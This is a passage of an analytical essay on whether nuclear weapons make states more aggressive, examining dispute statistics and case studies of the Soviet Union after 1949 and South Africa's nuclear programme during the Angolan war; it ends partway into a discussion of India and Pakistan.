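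The groups are also poorly suited to the question. Only five of the ten nuclear states existed before 1875 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), so the sample leaves out India, Pakistan and Israel and all of their wars. Only ten of the 130 pairs in the nuclear group consist of two nuclear states, although the paradox mainly concerns such pairs. The design also counts every pair in the group as nuclear from 1945, even if neither state had the bomb until later. For example, it counts China's pairs with Turkey, Greece and Colombia as nuclear during the Korean War, when Chinese troops fought units from all three countries more than a decade before China's first test.

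The comparison group includes Germany's relations with Belgium and the Netherlands, which became peaceful after 1945 partly because Germany was defeated, occupied and later allied with its former victims. Olmedo González's method also assumes that nuclear weapons had no effect on the comparison group, which is hard to believe for NATO members because their alliance relied on American nuclear weapons.

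His figures are more useful for judging how surprising the absence of war between nuclear powers is. If Rauchhaus's nuclear pairs had fought at the nuclear group's pre-1945 rate, we would expect about 13 dyad-years of war in 805, and seeing none would be extremely unlikely. If their rate had also fallen by 89 per cent for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, we would expect only 1.4, and would see none about a quarter of the time. The strength of the evidence for nuclear peace therefore depends heavily on how peaceful the great powers would have become without nuclear weapons, which is what Mueller and Jervis disagreed about.

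### Fighting through others

All of these studies count only direct conflict between governments. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think this is why earlier results were mixed. They added a measure of indirect conflict to a large statistical analysis and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict.

This finding could reconcile Bell and Miller's results with the stability-instability paradox. Two nuclear rivals might fight each other no more often than before they had nuclear weapons but compete more through other countries' wars, and militarized dispute data would miss the increase. The finding also supports Kontorovich's warning about proxies. But nuclear powers tend to have the money and reach to arm combatants in other countries' wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have done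 so without nuclear weapons. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that dispute data leave out indirect conflict than that nuclear weapons cause it.

### Choosing a design

For war between nuclear powers, a plain count with a margin of error is more informative than a regression coefficient. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain no wars in 1,115 dyad-years, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.7 per 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If Kargil counts as a war, the upper limit is about 4.3. Both figures are well below the 15.7 per 1,000 that Olmedo González reports for his nuclear group before 1945, so nuclear powers have clearly fought each other less than great powers used to, though the count can't explain why.

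A study of whether nuclear states start disputes with new opponents has to include pairs of states that had never fought, as Bell and Miller did, because a sample limited to established rivals would exclude those disputes. But the analyst should compare each pair's record before and after one state acquired nuclear weapons, and check whether rising powers that never acquired them started disputes with new opponents at the same rate.

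Analysts can account for the fact that endangered states are the ones that seek the bomb by using an instrument, as Gartzke and Jo do, if they can find a good one. For a single rivalry, they can use synthetic control to compare the pair with a weighted mix of other pairs, provided there are enough years of data before both sides acquired nuclear weapons.

The natural way to test whether a particular state became more or less aggressive is to compare its years with and without the bomb, counting disputes it started separately from disputes started against it. The last few years before acquisition also need separate treatment. This comparison requires a reasonably long record from before the bomb, and the Soviet Union has only four such years after 1945.

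## The Soviet Union

In James Fearon's comparison on Good Authority, the Soviet Union is one of only two states that had a higher rate of disputes after acquiring nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and over the next thirteen years it approved the invasion of South Korea, threatened the Western position in Berlin and put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The bomb may have emboldened Moscow, but it had been challenging its former allies since 1945, and the few years between the end of the war and the first test are a poor basis for comparison.

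### A four-year baseline

Fearon graphs the Soviet dispute rate for 1945 to 1948 without listing the disputes behind it. If there were 12, the observed rate would be 3 a year, but disputes come irregularly, so the true average could easily be 2 or 4. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that average would be 1.6 to 5.2 a year. For 8 disputes it would be 0.9 to 3.9, and for 16 it would be 2.3 to 6.5.

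The estimate for the nuclear years is much more precise. An average of 4 disputes a year from 1949 to 2001 would mean 212 disputes and a range of 3.5 to 4.6 a year, which lies entirely inside the range for the earlier period's 12 disputes. Even if the underlying rate had not changed in 1949, chance would make the first four years at least this much calmer about one time in five. One dispute often leads to another, so these figures understate the uncertainty.

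Coding rules matter more than usual here because the count is so small. If the corrections by Miller and his co-authors removed about 15 per cent of these 12 disputes, as they do for the data as a whole, the rate would fall from 3 a year to about 2.5. In *MID data*, Gibler also lists 401 disputes that rest only on a protest. Soviet patrols seized many Japanese fishing boats after the war, and a protest from Tokyo could turn a seizure into a dispute. But Japan isn't counted as a state in the data between its surrender in 1945 and the end of the occupation in 1952, so the same Soviet behaviour could count in the nuclear years and not before them. West Germany enters the data only in 1955. The number of states roughly tripled between 1945 and 2001, so there were more governments with which Moscow could have disputes. Fearon's year effects correct for this only to the extent that it affected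 every state equally.

### Longer baselines

Using the years from 1923 to 1938 would make the baseline four times as long, but the Soviet Union was then poorer and more isolated, with no troops in central Europe. Its most dangerous neighbour was Japan, which occupied Manchuria from 1931 and ceased to be a military rival in 1945. The result would also depend on the last year included. Extending the baseline to 1940 would add a large battle with Japan on the Mongolian border, the invasions of Poland and Finland, and the annexation of the Baltic states, which might turn the rise after 1949 into a fall.

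Olmedo González's baseline begins in 1875 and so covers even more years, but most of them belong to the tsarist empire, which had a different government and different disputes.

Researchers could also lengthen the baseline by dating acquisition from the ability to deliver a weapon, as Bell does for Britain. If that means the ability to hit the United States, the Soviet Union's nuclear years begin in the mid-1950s, when it put long-range bombers into service. This gives a baseline of about ten years, but the Korean War then falls in the non-nuclear period, and Soviet aircraft could reach Western Europe even before the mid-1950s.

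The United States may be more useful for comparison than any earlier Soviet period. It had the bomb both before and after 1949, so its own acquisition can't explain a change in its disputes after that year. If its disputes with third countries rose as much as the Soviet Union's did, the Cold War would be the likelier cause of both increases. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet bomb may have changed American behaviour too.

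### Challenges before the bomb

Stalin began three serious confrontations while only the United States had nuclear weapons. In March 1946, he kept Soviet troops in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, then pulled them out in May under American and United Nations pressure. That August, Moscow demanded a share in defending the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. It dropped the demand in the autumn, after the United States sent warships. In June 1948, Soviet forces cut the land and water routes to the Western sectors of Berlin. They lifted the blockade in May 1949, more than three months before the first Soviet nuclear test.

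Avey's *Tempting Fate* traces the Berlin crisis to Soviet alarm over American policy in Germany. Avey expects a powerful state without nuclear weapons to limit its challenges to a nuclear rival, because looking more dangerous would give the rival more to gain from using the bomb. Stalin did limit the blockade, closing the roads and railways but not shooting down the aircraft supplying the city. If Avey is right about the reason, the Soviet bomb could have weakened this restraint, and we would expect Moscow to have used more force after 1949 than before.

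The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes a motive that suggests the opposite. According to a summary of the book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Stalin worried after Hiroshima that the bomb had altered the balance of power. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway explains that Stalin wanted both to build his own bomb quickly and to deny the Americans any diplomatic advantage from theirs. Stalin thought that if the Americans intimidated him once, they would keep doing it, so he rebuked his foreign minister, Molotov, for being too soft. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. He didn't expect a war soon, but he was willing to raise tension to show that he couldn't be intimidated. If that was his main motive, the American monopoly helped cause the early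 disputes, and a Soviet bomb should have reduced them by giving Stalin less reason to demonstrate his resolve.

The order of events was also partly an accident. Holloway says that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project, expected to finish the bomb in 1947, but problems with plutonium production closed his first reactor for a year. If Kurchatov had kept to his schedule, the Berlin blockade would have come after the Soviet bomb, and people would probably now cite the blockade as a leading example of emboldenment.

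### Why Stalin approved the Korean War

Korea is an unusually good test because Stalin received much the same request before and after he had the bomb. *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (Kim Donggil, 2011), which draws on Soviet archives, reports that the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin at least 48 times for permission to invade the South.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 1949 | Stalin refuses Kim Il Sung's request in Moscow |
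| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test |
| 23 September 1949 | President Truman announces that the Soviet Union has tested a bomb |
| 24 September 1949 | The Soviet Politburo refuses even a limited attack |
| 30 October 1949 | Stalin rebukes his ambassador for not restraining North Korea |
| 16 December 1949 | Stalin agrees with Mao that China needs three to five years of peace |
| 12 January 1950 | Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, leaves South Korea outside the US "defensive perimeter" |
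| 30 January 1950 | Stalin tells Kim Il Sung that he will support an invasion |
| April 1950 | Stalin and Kim Il Sung discuss the plan in Moscow |
| 25 June 1950 | North Korea invades |

Kim Donggil argues from these dates that neither the bomb nor the communist victory in China changed Stalin's mind, because he went on refusing after both. The September refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stalin had kept the test secret and a bomb can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. The Politburo also decided only a day after Truman's announcement, which left almost no time to see how Washington would react. But Stalin was no bolder at the end of October, when he warned that provocations in Korea could "induce the adversary to launch a big war", and he still favoured peace in December.

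*Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) reports that when Stalin considered the limited attack in September, he asked the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang about the strength of both armies, the guerrillas in the South, public opinion there and the likely American response. The embassy's chargé d'affaires, Grigorii Tunkin, advised against attacking. He argued that North Korea couldn't win quickly and that the Americans, after losing China, would do everything they could to save South Korea.

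The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that in April 1950 Stalin gave Kim Il Sung three reasons why the United States wouldn't fight for Korea: the Americans hadn't fought to save China, information from the United States confirmed that the mood there was against intervention, and the Soviet bomb made the Americans less likely to act. This is the most direct evidence that the bomb influenced Stalin's decision to support Kim, but he mentioned the bomb last. He had also already decided to support Kim by then, so he may have been giving reasons that would reassure Kim.

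Historians disagree about the main reason Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea. Weathersby thinks he expected the Americans to stay out, partly because of Acheson's speech. Matray thinks the speech had little if any effect. In his account, Stalin feared American intervention until the war began, and he approved the invasion out of weakness because he expected the South to attack eventually. Kim Donggil emphasizes the treaty that Stalin was negotiating with Mao in January 1950, which cost the Soviet Union its railway and naval privileges in north-eastern China and increased his distrust of Mao. In Kim's account, a war in Korea would set China against the United States, keep China dependent on Moscow, and give the Soviet Union time to strengthen its position in Europe.

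A letter that Stalin dictated in August 1950 supports this last explanation. In it, according to Roos (2022), he presented the war as a way to entangle the United States in Asia and distract it from Europe. But American troops were already fighting in Korea by then, so Stalin had good reason to tell an ally that he had wanted them there all along. According to the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, other scholars stress that he agreed to the war only after Kim Il Sung assured him that the South would fall within weeks, too fast for Washington to rescue it.

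None of these explanations depends on the bomb as the main cause. If Stalin expected a quick victory, he didn't need a nuclear shield. If he feared American intervention to the end, he can't have had much faith in that shield. If he wanted the Americans to intervene, the bomb might have reassured him that they wouldn't also attack the Soviet Union, but he still told Kim Il Sung that Soviet troops wouldn't fight and relied on China to help. The bomb probably made approval a little easier, but China's revolution, the treaty with Mao and the apparent American mood had all changed more between October and January than Soviet nuclear strength had.

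Korea also adds less to the Soviet dispute count than one might expect, because approving an ally's invasion isn't a threat, display or use of force by the Soviet Union. A dispute dataset would record North Korea as the attacker, so Stalin's decision in January 1950 to approve the invasion doesn't explain the higher Soviet rate after 1949.

### Berlin again, and Cuba

The crises over Berlin allow a second comparison of the years before and after 1949, since they involved the same city and much the same dispute over Germany's future. In November 1958, Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, renewed the demand with a new deadline in June 1961, and let that one pass too. In August 1961, East Germany closed the border inside the city and began to build the Wall. American and Soviet tanks faced each other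 at a crossing point that October and then withdrew.

Nuclear threats were far more prominent in this crisis than in 1948. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and he might not have set an ultimatum without them. Yet Moscow's conventional military action was less forceful than in 1948, when it did not have the bomb. On the hostility scale, a blockade is level 4, a tank stand-off level 3 and an ultimatum at most level 2, and cutting off a city's supplies is a more forceful act than setting a deadline. If the bomb had freed Moscow from the limits that Avey describes, we would expect the opposite. However, the United States had far more nuclear weapons in 1958 than in 1948, which gave Khrushchev his own reasons for restraint.

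He also had strong reasons to act that didn't depend on the Soviet arsenal. Well over two million people had left East Germany since 1949, many of them through Berlin, and West Germany was rearming inside NATO.

The Cuban missile crisis could not have happened without Soviet nuclear weapons, because it was a dispute over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles there in 1962 to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in 1961, and to offset a large American lead in missiles that could reach the other side's territory. After the United States discovered the Soviet missiles and imposed a naval blockade, he agreed to remove them in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

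The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that nuclear weapons can cause a crisis. But Khrushchev was trying to make up for a weak arsenal, not using a secure one as a shield for a conventional attack, so the crisis might not have happened if he had already had enough missiles at home. The crisis also shows that the number of disputes is a poor measure of danger. It was probably the closest the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war, yet it adds no more to the yearly count than a minor border incident would.

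### American–Soviet conflict over time

Bailo and Goldsmith plotted their scores for conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over time. Conflict increased immediately after the United States acquired the bomb in 1945. It showed no clear further jump after the Soviet Union acquired its own in 1949, as it should have if the bomb emboldened Moscow against its main rival, and it eventually declined substantially. Conflict between China and the United States followed the same pattern, with no clear jump after China's test in 1964.

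Bailo and Goldsmith present this only as description. They couldn't apply synthetic control because the United States and the Soviet Union had only four peacetime years between the Second World War and the Soviet test. The two countries had been allies during the war, so the rise after 1945 coincides with the end of their alliance as well as with the American bomb, and the graph can't separate their effects.

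The absence of a jump in disputes has another weakness as evidence, because dispute data cover only overt acts. They would miss the most sustained fighting that ever took place between the Soviet Union and the United States, which began in November 1950, just over a year after the Soviet test. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea. Moscow hid their role, and Washington kept quiet about what it knew, partly to avoid pressure for a wider war.

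Bailo and Goldsmith also warn against treating the American–Soviet rivalry as proof of the stability-instability paradox. Strategists developed the theory mainly with this rivalry in mind, so the rivalry is hardly an independent test of it.

### Emboldenment, the Cold War, or learning

The higher Soviet dispute rate might reflect emboldenment, the onset of the Cold War, or a reckless early period that ended once leaders learned how dangerous nuclear crises were. Each explanation implies a different pattern of disputes over time.

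| Explanation | 1945–48 | 1949–62 | 1963–91 | After 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emboldenment | Restraint | More Soviet challenges | Challenges stay frequent | Challenges stay frequent |
| Onset of the Cold War | Disputes already rising | Frequent disputes, including for the United States | Disputes rise and fall with relations | Large fall in disputes with the West |
| Recklessness, then learning | Restraint | More challenges, and riskier ones | Fewer direct confrontations | Caution lasts if new leaders share the lesson |

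The Cold War explanation fits the first two periods best. Soviet conduct in Iran, Turkey and Berlin is hard to describe as restraint, and American–Soviet conflict began to increase before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. The later decline in conflict also counts against the idea that nuclear weapons had a lasting emboldening effect, since both countries had enormous arsenals throughout that period.

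The argument that Soviet leaders learned caution is more convincing after 1962. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and signed a partial nuclear test ban, and Khrushchev and his successors never again challenged the Western powers in Berlin as directly. But they didn't become cautious everywhere. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and in 1973, after Soviet leaders suggested that they might send forces to the Middle East, the United States put its forces on nuclear alert.

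The dates also fit the learning argument poorly. Berlin and Cuba came nine to thirteen years after the first Soviet test, which is late if the cause was a new nuclear state's recklessness. This is a bigger problem for Horowitz, who measures experience in years, than for Cohen. One could instead count from the late 1950s, when Soviet missiles could first reach the United States, but an analyst who chooses the starting date after seeing the crises can make almost any pattern fit.

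A yearly count of the disputes that Moscow started between 1945 and 1962 could help distinguish between these explanations. Limiting it to countries in the data for the whole period would remove the effect of new states. A rise in 1946 and 1947 followed by a levelling off would favour the Cold War explanation. A rise after 1949 would favour emboldenment if Soviet challenges to non-nuclear neighbours such as Turkey and Iran also increased more than American disputes with third countries did. Archival records of other plans that Stalin rejected before 1949 and reconsidered afterwards would help even more, because they could show whether he thought the bomb had changed what he could get away with.

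Russia kept its nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended, so its disputes after 1991 provide another test. If its disputes with long-standing opponents such as Norway, Turkey and Japan became less frequent, that would suggest that the Cold War had more effect on them than nuclear weapons did. Counting all of Russia's disputes would be misleading, because the Soviet collapse also created fourteen new states, several of which soon had disputes with Moscow.

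## South Africa

South Africa is the other exception in James Fearon's comparison on Good Authority. It was in more disputes a year, and started more, in the years he counts as nuclear (1982 to 1990) than in the rest of 1945 to 2001. But it was also at war in Angola for most of those nuclear years, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that the bomb made it more aggressive. In *Apartheid and Aggression*, a chapter of his book on new nuclear states, Bell (2021) uses interviews and archives to argue that the bomb did have this effect. His argument depends heavily on when South Africa became a nuclear state.

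### The programme

*South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) reports that South Africa first studied nuclear explosives for use in mining. In 1974, Prime Minister John Vorster approved an explosive device and an underground test site in the Kalahari Desert. Engineers planned to test a device containing no weapons-grade uranium in August 1977, but a Soviet satellite found the site on 30 July. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and under international pressure South Africa covered the two test shafts with concrete and left the site.

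Engineers built another device in 1978, and by November 1979 they had the 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium it needed. They could have exploded it underground, but no aircraft could deliver it. Armscor, the state arms company, completed its first deliverable prototype in April 1982 according to its own officials, or in December 1982 according to international inspectors. In August 1987 it completed the first model that met its own standards, and a modified Buccaneer bomber could carry that model.

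Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, dates a usable arsenal even later. He examined the weapon designs for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1993. He writes that a serious safety defect kept the programme from delivering any usable device between 1982 and 1988. The programme delivered most of its usable weapons in 1988 and 1989. The final stock was one demonstration device, five complete weapons and one that Armscor never finished.

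F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and that November approved dismantling the country's nuclear weapons. Technicians took them apart one at a time, which preserved some deterrent until the last one was gone. They had essentially finished when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993.

The government adopted a three-stage strategy for its nuclear weapons in April 1978. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would tell Western governments privately, hoping they would intervene to prevent a nuclear test. If they didn't, it would reveal the bomb, perhaps by testing it underground. André Buys, who later chaired Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, told Bell that the next step would have been to explode a weapon over the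 ocean, a thousand kilometres to the south. Planners also discussed using nuclear weapons on invading troops, but the politicians never approved this.

### How the date changes the count

Bell dates acquisition to late 1979 because a government needs only a testable device to threaten a test. Officials told him they could have conducted one within days. But the threat was weaker than this suggests. The enrichment plant had broken down in August 1979 and produced no more weapons-grade uranium until July 1981, so a test would have used up the whole arsenal. South Africa had also abandoned its test shafts, and Barletta and Ellington record no further work on them until 1988.

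South Africa averaged 1.25 militarized disputes a year in the ten years before Bell's date and 1.55 in the ten years after, a difference of only about three disputes in a decade. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a rise of this size roughly one time in three.

Choosing a different date for South Africa's acquisition of the bomb could change whether the bomb appears to increase or reduce disputes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that South Africa had 1.5 disputes in every year of its war in Angola, from 1975 to 1988, and 0.2 in every other year, and that the bomb had no effect. The table compares the ten years before each possible date with the nuclear years up to 1990.

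| First nuclear year | What South Africa had | Disputes a year, ten years before | Disputes a year, nuclear years | Apparent effect of the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | A device it could test | 0.85 | 1.26 | +49% |
| 1982 | A deliverable prototype | 1.11 | 1.21 | +9% |
| 1988 | Usable weapons, according to Kelley | 1.50 | 0.63 | −58% |

Fearon uses every non-nuclear year from 1945 to 2001 as his baseline. For South Africa, that would make the bomb appear to triple the dispute rate, from 0.39 to 1.21. But the baseline includes three decades in which Portuguese colonies and white-ruled Rhodesia separated South Africa from most of its potential enemies.

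### Operations in Angola

The war in Angola grew out of a war over Namibia, then called South West Africa, which South Africa ruled. The independence movement SWAPO had been fighting there since 1966, and it gained bases in Angola when Portuguese rule collapsed. South Africa invaded Angola in 1975, in Operation Savannah, believing it had American support. Its troops came within striking distance of the capital, Luanda. But 36,000 Cuban soldiers arrived to defend the new Marxist government, Congress cut off American aid to the government's opponents, and South Africa withdrew.

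Bell lists three major operations in Angola from 1977 to 1979 and fourteen from 1980 to 1982. The table gives the deepest target he lists for each.

| Operation | Date | Deepest target | Distance from the border (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before late 1979** | | | |
| Seiljag | February 1978 | Yati Strip | 14 |
| Reindeer | May 1978 | Cassinga | 253 |
| Rekstok | March 1979 | Mongua | 74 |
| **After late 1979** | | | |
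| Sceptic | May 1980 | Chifufua | 180 |
| Vastrap | July 1980 | Cuamato | 35 |
| Klipklop | July 1980 | Chitado | 5 |
| Wishbone | December 1980 | Xangongo | 69 |
| Carnation | June 1981 | Ongiva | 34 |
| Konyn | August 1981 | Chibemba | 155 |
| Protea | August 1981 | Cahama | 122 |
| Daisy | November 1981 | Indungo | 300 |
| Mispel | November 1981 | Ongiva | 34 |
| Kerslig | November 1981 | Luanda | 891 |
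| Makro | December 1981 | Ongiva | 34 |
| Super | March 1982 | Iona | 33 |
| Meebos I | March 1982 | Evale | 93 |
| Meebos II | July 1982 | Cassinga | 253 |

The number of operations rose almost fivefold, but their median depth hardly changed, at 74 kilometres before late 1979 and 81 afterwards. The length of the troops' stays changed more. At Cassinga in 1978, paratroopers dropped in and aircraft took them out. In Operation Sceptic, ground forces hunted SWAPO fighters inside Angola for about three weeks. Operation Protea involved more than 4,000 troops, and afterwards South Africa kept forces in Cunene province semi-permanently.

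South Africa's aims also grew. In a 1979 paper for the State Security Council, Magnus Malan, who headed the armed forces and later became defence minister, proposed keeping Angola unstable until it had an anti-Marxist government. South Africa also became more willing to risk a clash with Angola's allies. In November 1983, a Soviet diplomat warned that Moscow would give Angola all the support it needed to protect its territory. South Africa still launched another large invasion, Operation Askari.

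These changes barely affect a count of disputes under the six-month rule, because all fourteen operations might count as one or two long disputes with Angola. This may be why Bell finds a large rise in operations but only a small one in disputes.

The number of operations that count as before the bomb also depends on when the nuclear years are taken to start. If they start in 1982, as in Fearon's comparison, eleven of the fourteen operations came before the bomb.

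### What the officers said

The bomb could have influenced these decisions by acting as insurance. Suppose an invasion would gain South Africa 20 units but carry a 10 per cent chance of Soviet escalation, which would lose it 300. The expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain, so South Africa does not invade. If revealing a bomb would bring in the United States and stop the escalation half the time, the expected loss falls to 15, and the invasion becomes worthwhile.

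Bell has good evidence that South African leaders feared escalation. Major General Gert Opperman recalled commanding an operation 250 kilometres inside Zambia and being ordered to withdraw overnight, although he wanted another week or two. Colonel Jan Breytenbach thought three battalions could have held Cunene province, but he also thought "the Russians would come back en masse". The diplomat Victor Zazeraj said the air force avoided Soviet pilots because "you don't want to scratch the bear".

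He also has evidence that officials saw the bomb as protection against escalation. Buys said this was "absolutely" the purpose of the strategy, and Major General Johann Dippenaar described the weapons as a way of responding "even if things go terribly wrong". Very few people knew about the programme, but this isn't a serious problem for the argument, because the leaders in Pretoria who approved each cross-border operation knew about the bomb.

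Bell infers from these two beliefs that the bomb made leaders more willing to attack. The inference is reasonable, but he quotes nobody who remembers a minister citing the bomb as a reason to approve an operation. Zazeraj came closest when he said that the enemy's belief in the bomb made the military's life "a whole lot easier". Other officials disagreed. David Steward, de Klerk's former chief of staff, called the idea of gaining political leverage from the weapons "completely cock-eyed". Bell rightly points out that former officials have reasons to deny that the weapons were useful, but people who planned nuclear strategy also have reasons to believe that their work mattered. The written record may never settle this, because officials destroyed the programme's last policy documents on the day de Klerk revealed it.

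Kelley also found few signs that the armed forces had helped plan the weapons. The programme's documents contained hardly any military requirements, and nobody had specified the explosive yield, which an officer would need to know to plan an attack. He thinks the weapons were unsuited to the war. That matters less for a strategy of threatening a test, but makes it harder to believe that generals planned their campaigns around the bomb.

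### Other reasons for escalation

The strongest rival explanation is that P. W. Botha replaced Vorster as prime minister in September 1978. Vorster had hesitated to take the war into Angola. At the end of 1977, he and his advisers agreed to hit SWAPO harder, but in secret and without aircraft. Botha approved a more active role for the armed forces, and the State Security Council, which he and Malan dominated, took over foreign policy from the cabinet. Malan's plan for Angola dates from 1979, so he probably wrote it before the device was ready that November.

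Bell considers whether a new prime minister could explain the change he finds in Britain after 1955, and answers that Eden and Churchill agreed on most foreign policy. He doesn't consider the same explanation for South Africa, where Botha and his predecessor differed over how far to take the war. The timing is some evidence against it. By late 1979, Botha had been in office for more than a year, and his forces had launched only one modest operation in Angola. The first ambitious one came about six months after the device was ready. But a new government also needs time to change its strategy and prepare an army for longer campaigns.

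American policy changed too. Ten of the fourteen operations took place after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and his administration was much friendlier to Pretoria than Jimmy Carter's had been. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Operation Protea. Bell argues that South Africa no longer trusted Washington and so didn't feel constrained by it. Yet he explains the 1975 invasion by the expectation of American support, so American encouragement might have influenced the later operations as well. Reagan's friendlier policy can't explain Operation Sceptic, though, which came eight months before he took office.

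The war itself gave South Africa more reason to attack. Cuban instructors had made SWAPO's fighters more effective, and SWAPO raids into Namibia were becoming more common before 1979. In early 1980, a few months before Operation Sceptic, Robert Mugabe won the election in Rhodesia, which became Zimbabwe. South Africa lost a friendly neighbour and saw that a free election in Namibia might bring SWAPO to power.

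Bell considers whether South Africa attacked more because its army had improved. Military spending rose from $359 million in 1970 to $2.24 billion in 1979. He replies that the growth was steady, with no jump in 1979, and that South African troops had already shown how far they could go in the 1975 invasion. His reply is convincing about how far into Angola the troops could advance, but less so about whether they could stay there for months, since a steadily improving army may become able to do that only after several years.

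### A bomb that others suspected

Completely secret nuclear weapons can't deter opponents, who don't know the weapons exist. But the country that owns them may take more risks because it could reveal them in an emergency, such as an invasion. South Africa should therefore be a better test of emboldenment than of deterrence. If its weapons had been completely secret, any early effect on its disputes would have had to come from its own choices.

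But other governments had strong suspicions. Moscow had found the test site in 1977. An American official quoted by the Nuclear Museum was "99 percent certain" that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test there. In September 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. A panel appointed by President Carter thought it probably wasn't one, but the CIA and other agencies disagreed. (South Africa didn't have enough uranium for its own device until that November, according to the former head of its nuclear agency.)

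South African leaders encouraged the suspicion that their country had nuclear weapons. Prime Minister P. W. Botha said in 1979 that the country's enemies might find it had "military weapons they don't know about". Two years later, according to Rabinowitz's *Advance Warning*, Foreign Minister Pik Botha promised Reagan that South Africa would not test a bomb without telling the United States first. By 1984, the CIA thought that South Africa's ambiguity forced its adversaries to assume it had nuclear weapons.

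South Africa's opponents could respond only to what they suspected, and they had grounds for suspicion from August 1977, more than two years before South Africa had a working device. SWAPO's raids became more common in the following months, and the Soviet Union later sent Angola more tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. If the suspected bomb had deterred them, they should have become more cautious. The suspicion may still have prevented something worse, but it didn't stop the gradual escalation that South African leaders feared.

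Cuban forces reportedly stayed well away from the Namibian border because the Cubans were convinced that South Africa had nuclear warheads for its artillery. Zazeraj told Bell that he heard this at a 2010 meeting with Jorge Risquet, who had managed Fidel Castro's policy in Africa. South Africa had considered nuclear artillery but never approved it.

### The battles of 1987–88

Cuban behaviour in 1988 contradicts part of this recollection. In 1987, the Angolan army marched on territory held by UNITA, a rebel movement that South Africa supported. South African troops drove it back to Cuito Cuanavale, a town in the south-east, but couldn't dislodge the last Angolan forces from the east bank of the river there. Castro sent reinforcements, and in the first half of 1988 a large Cuban force moved south towards Namibia. On 27 June, Cuban aircraft bombed South African positions at Calueque, just north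 of the border.

Castro later wrote that his soldiers had advanced at night, in groups of no more than 1,000, because South Africa might use nuclear weapons. That possibility changed how the Cubans advanced but did not stop them.

South Africa still feared escalation after it acquired nuclear weapons. Major General Roland de Vries told Bell that his forces couldn't attack Cuito Cuanavale from the west in 1987–88 because that might escalate the war. Bell uses this to show that fear of escalation held South Africa back, but by his own dating, South Africa had already had the bomb for eight years.

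Between June and October 1988, Armscor built a hangar over one of the Kalahari shafts and checked that the shaft could still be used for a test. Officials told Bell that a Cuban or Angolan move into Namibia might have triggered South Africa's nuclear strategy, so South Africa was probably preparing for one. It never had to decide whether to carry out the strategy. In December, it agreed to give up Namibia, and Cuba agreed to withdraw from Angola. South Africa had long demanded the Cuban withdrawal, but it also accepted an election that SWAPO was likely to win, after treating a SWAPO government in Namibia as unacceptable. By Kelley's dating, it made this concession just as its first usable weapons were arriving.

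### After the weapons were gone

South Africa is the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up, so researchers can also compare its disputes before and after disarmament. After disarming, it should have started fewer disputes if the weapons had emboldened it, and faced more if they had deterred its enemies.

Much else changed at about the same time. Namibia became independent in March 1990, the last Cuban troops left Angola in May 1991, the Soviet Union broke up that December, and South Africa held its first democratic election in April 1994. These changes could easily explain a fall in disputes on their own. The absence of new attacks also wouldn't show that the bomb had been useless as a deterrent, because the enemies it was meant to deter had left or made peace.

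The order of events also suggests that disarmament did not cause the calm. South Africa stopped fighting in Angola in 1988, before de Klerk took office, although the civil war there went on. The end of its own involvement made the weapons easier to give up. Buys told Bell that he was happy to see the programme end because the strategy had always depended on a threat, and the threat had disappeared.

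The months between the Angolan settlement and dismantlement are more informative, because South Africa then had most of its usable weapons and was no longer fighting in Angola. An emboldened state might have started new quarrels or delayed leaving Namibia. South Africa left Namibia, but de Klerk wanted sanctions lifted, which gave him a good reason to behave well whatever weapons he had. South Africa had also caused disputes by raiding neighbouring countries that sheltered the African National Congress, the main anti-apartheid movement. These raids lost their purpose when de Klerk legalized the movement in February 1990. The arsenal was still intact then, and he settled how to dismantle it five months later.

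## Rivals that both have nuclear weapons

India and Pakistan have by far the most violent record of any two nuclear powers, and supporters of the stability-instability paradox usually cite them first. But the two countries had already fought three wars by 1971, so judging the bomb's effect requires an estimate of how much they would have fought without it. Bailo and Goldsmith estimated this using synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for a pair of rivals from other pairs in which at least one country never acquired nuclear weapons. They applied the method to India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, the only three nuclear rivalries for which they had long enough records from before both sides were armed.

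### Building a stand-in

Bailo and Goldsmith began by scoring the conflict within each pair of states in each year. They reduced the five hostility levels to three by giving threats, displays and uses of force the same score of 2. War scores 3, and being a party without making any military move scores 1. (A threat of nuclear attack can be graver than a minor clash, so they didn't want to rank the middle levels.) Each state's score for the year is then:

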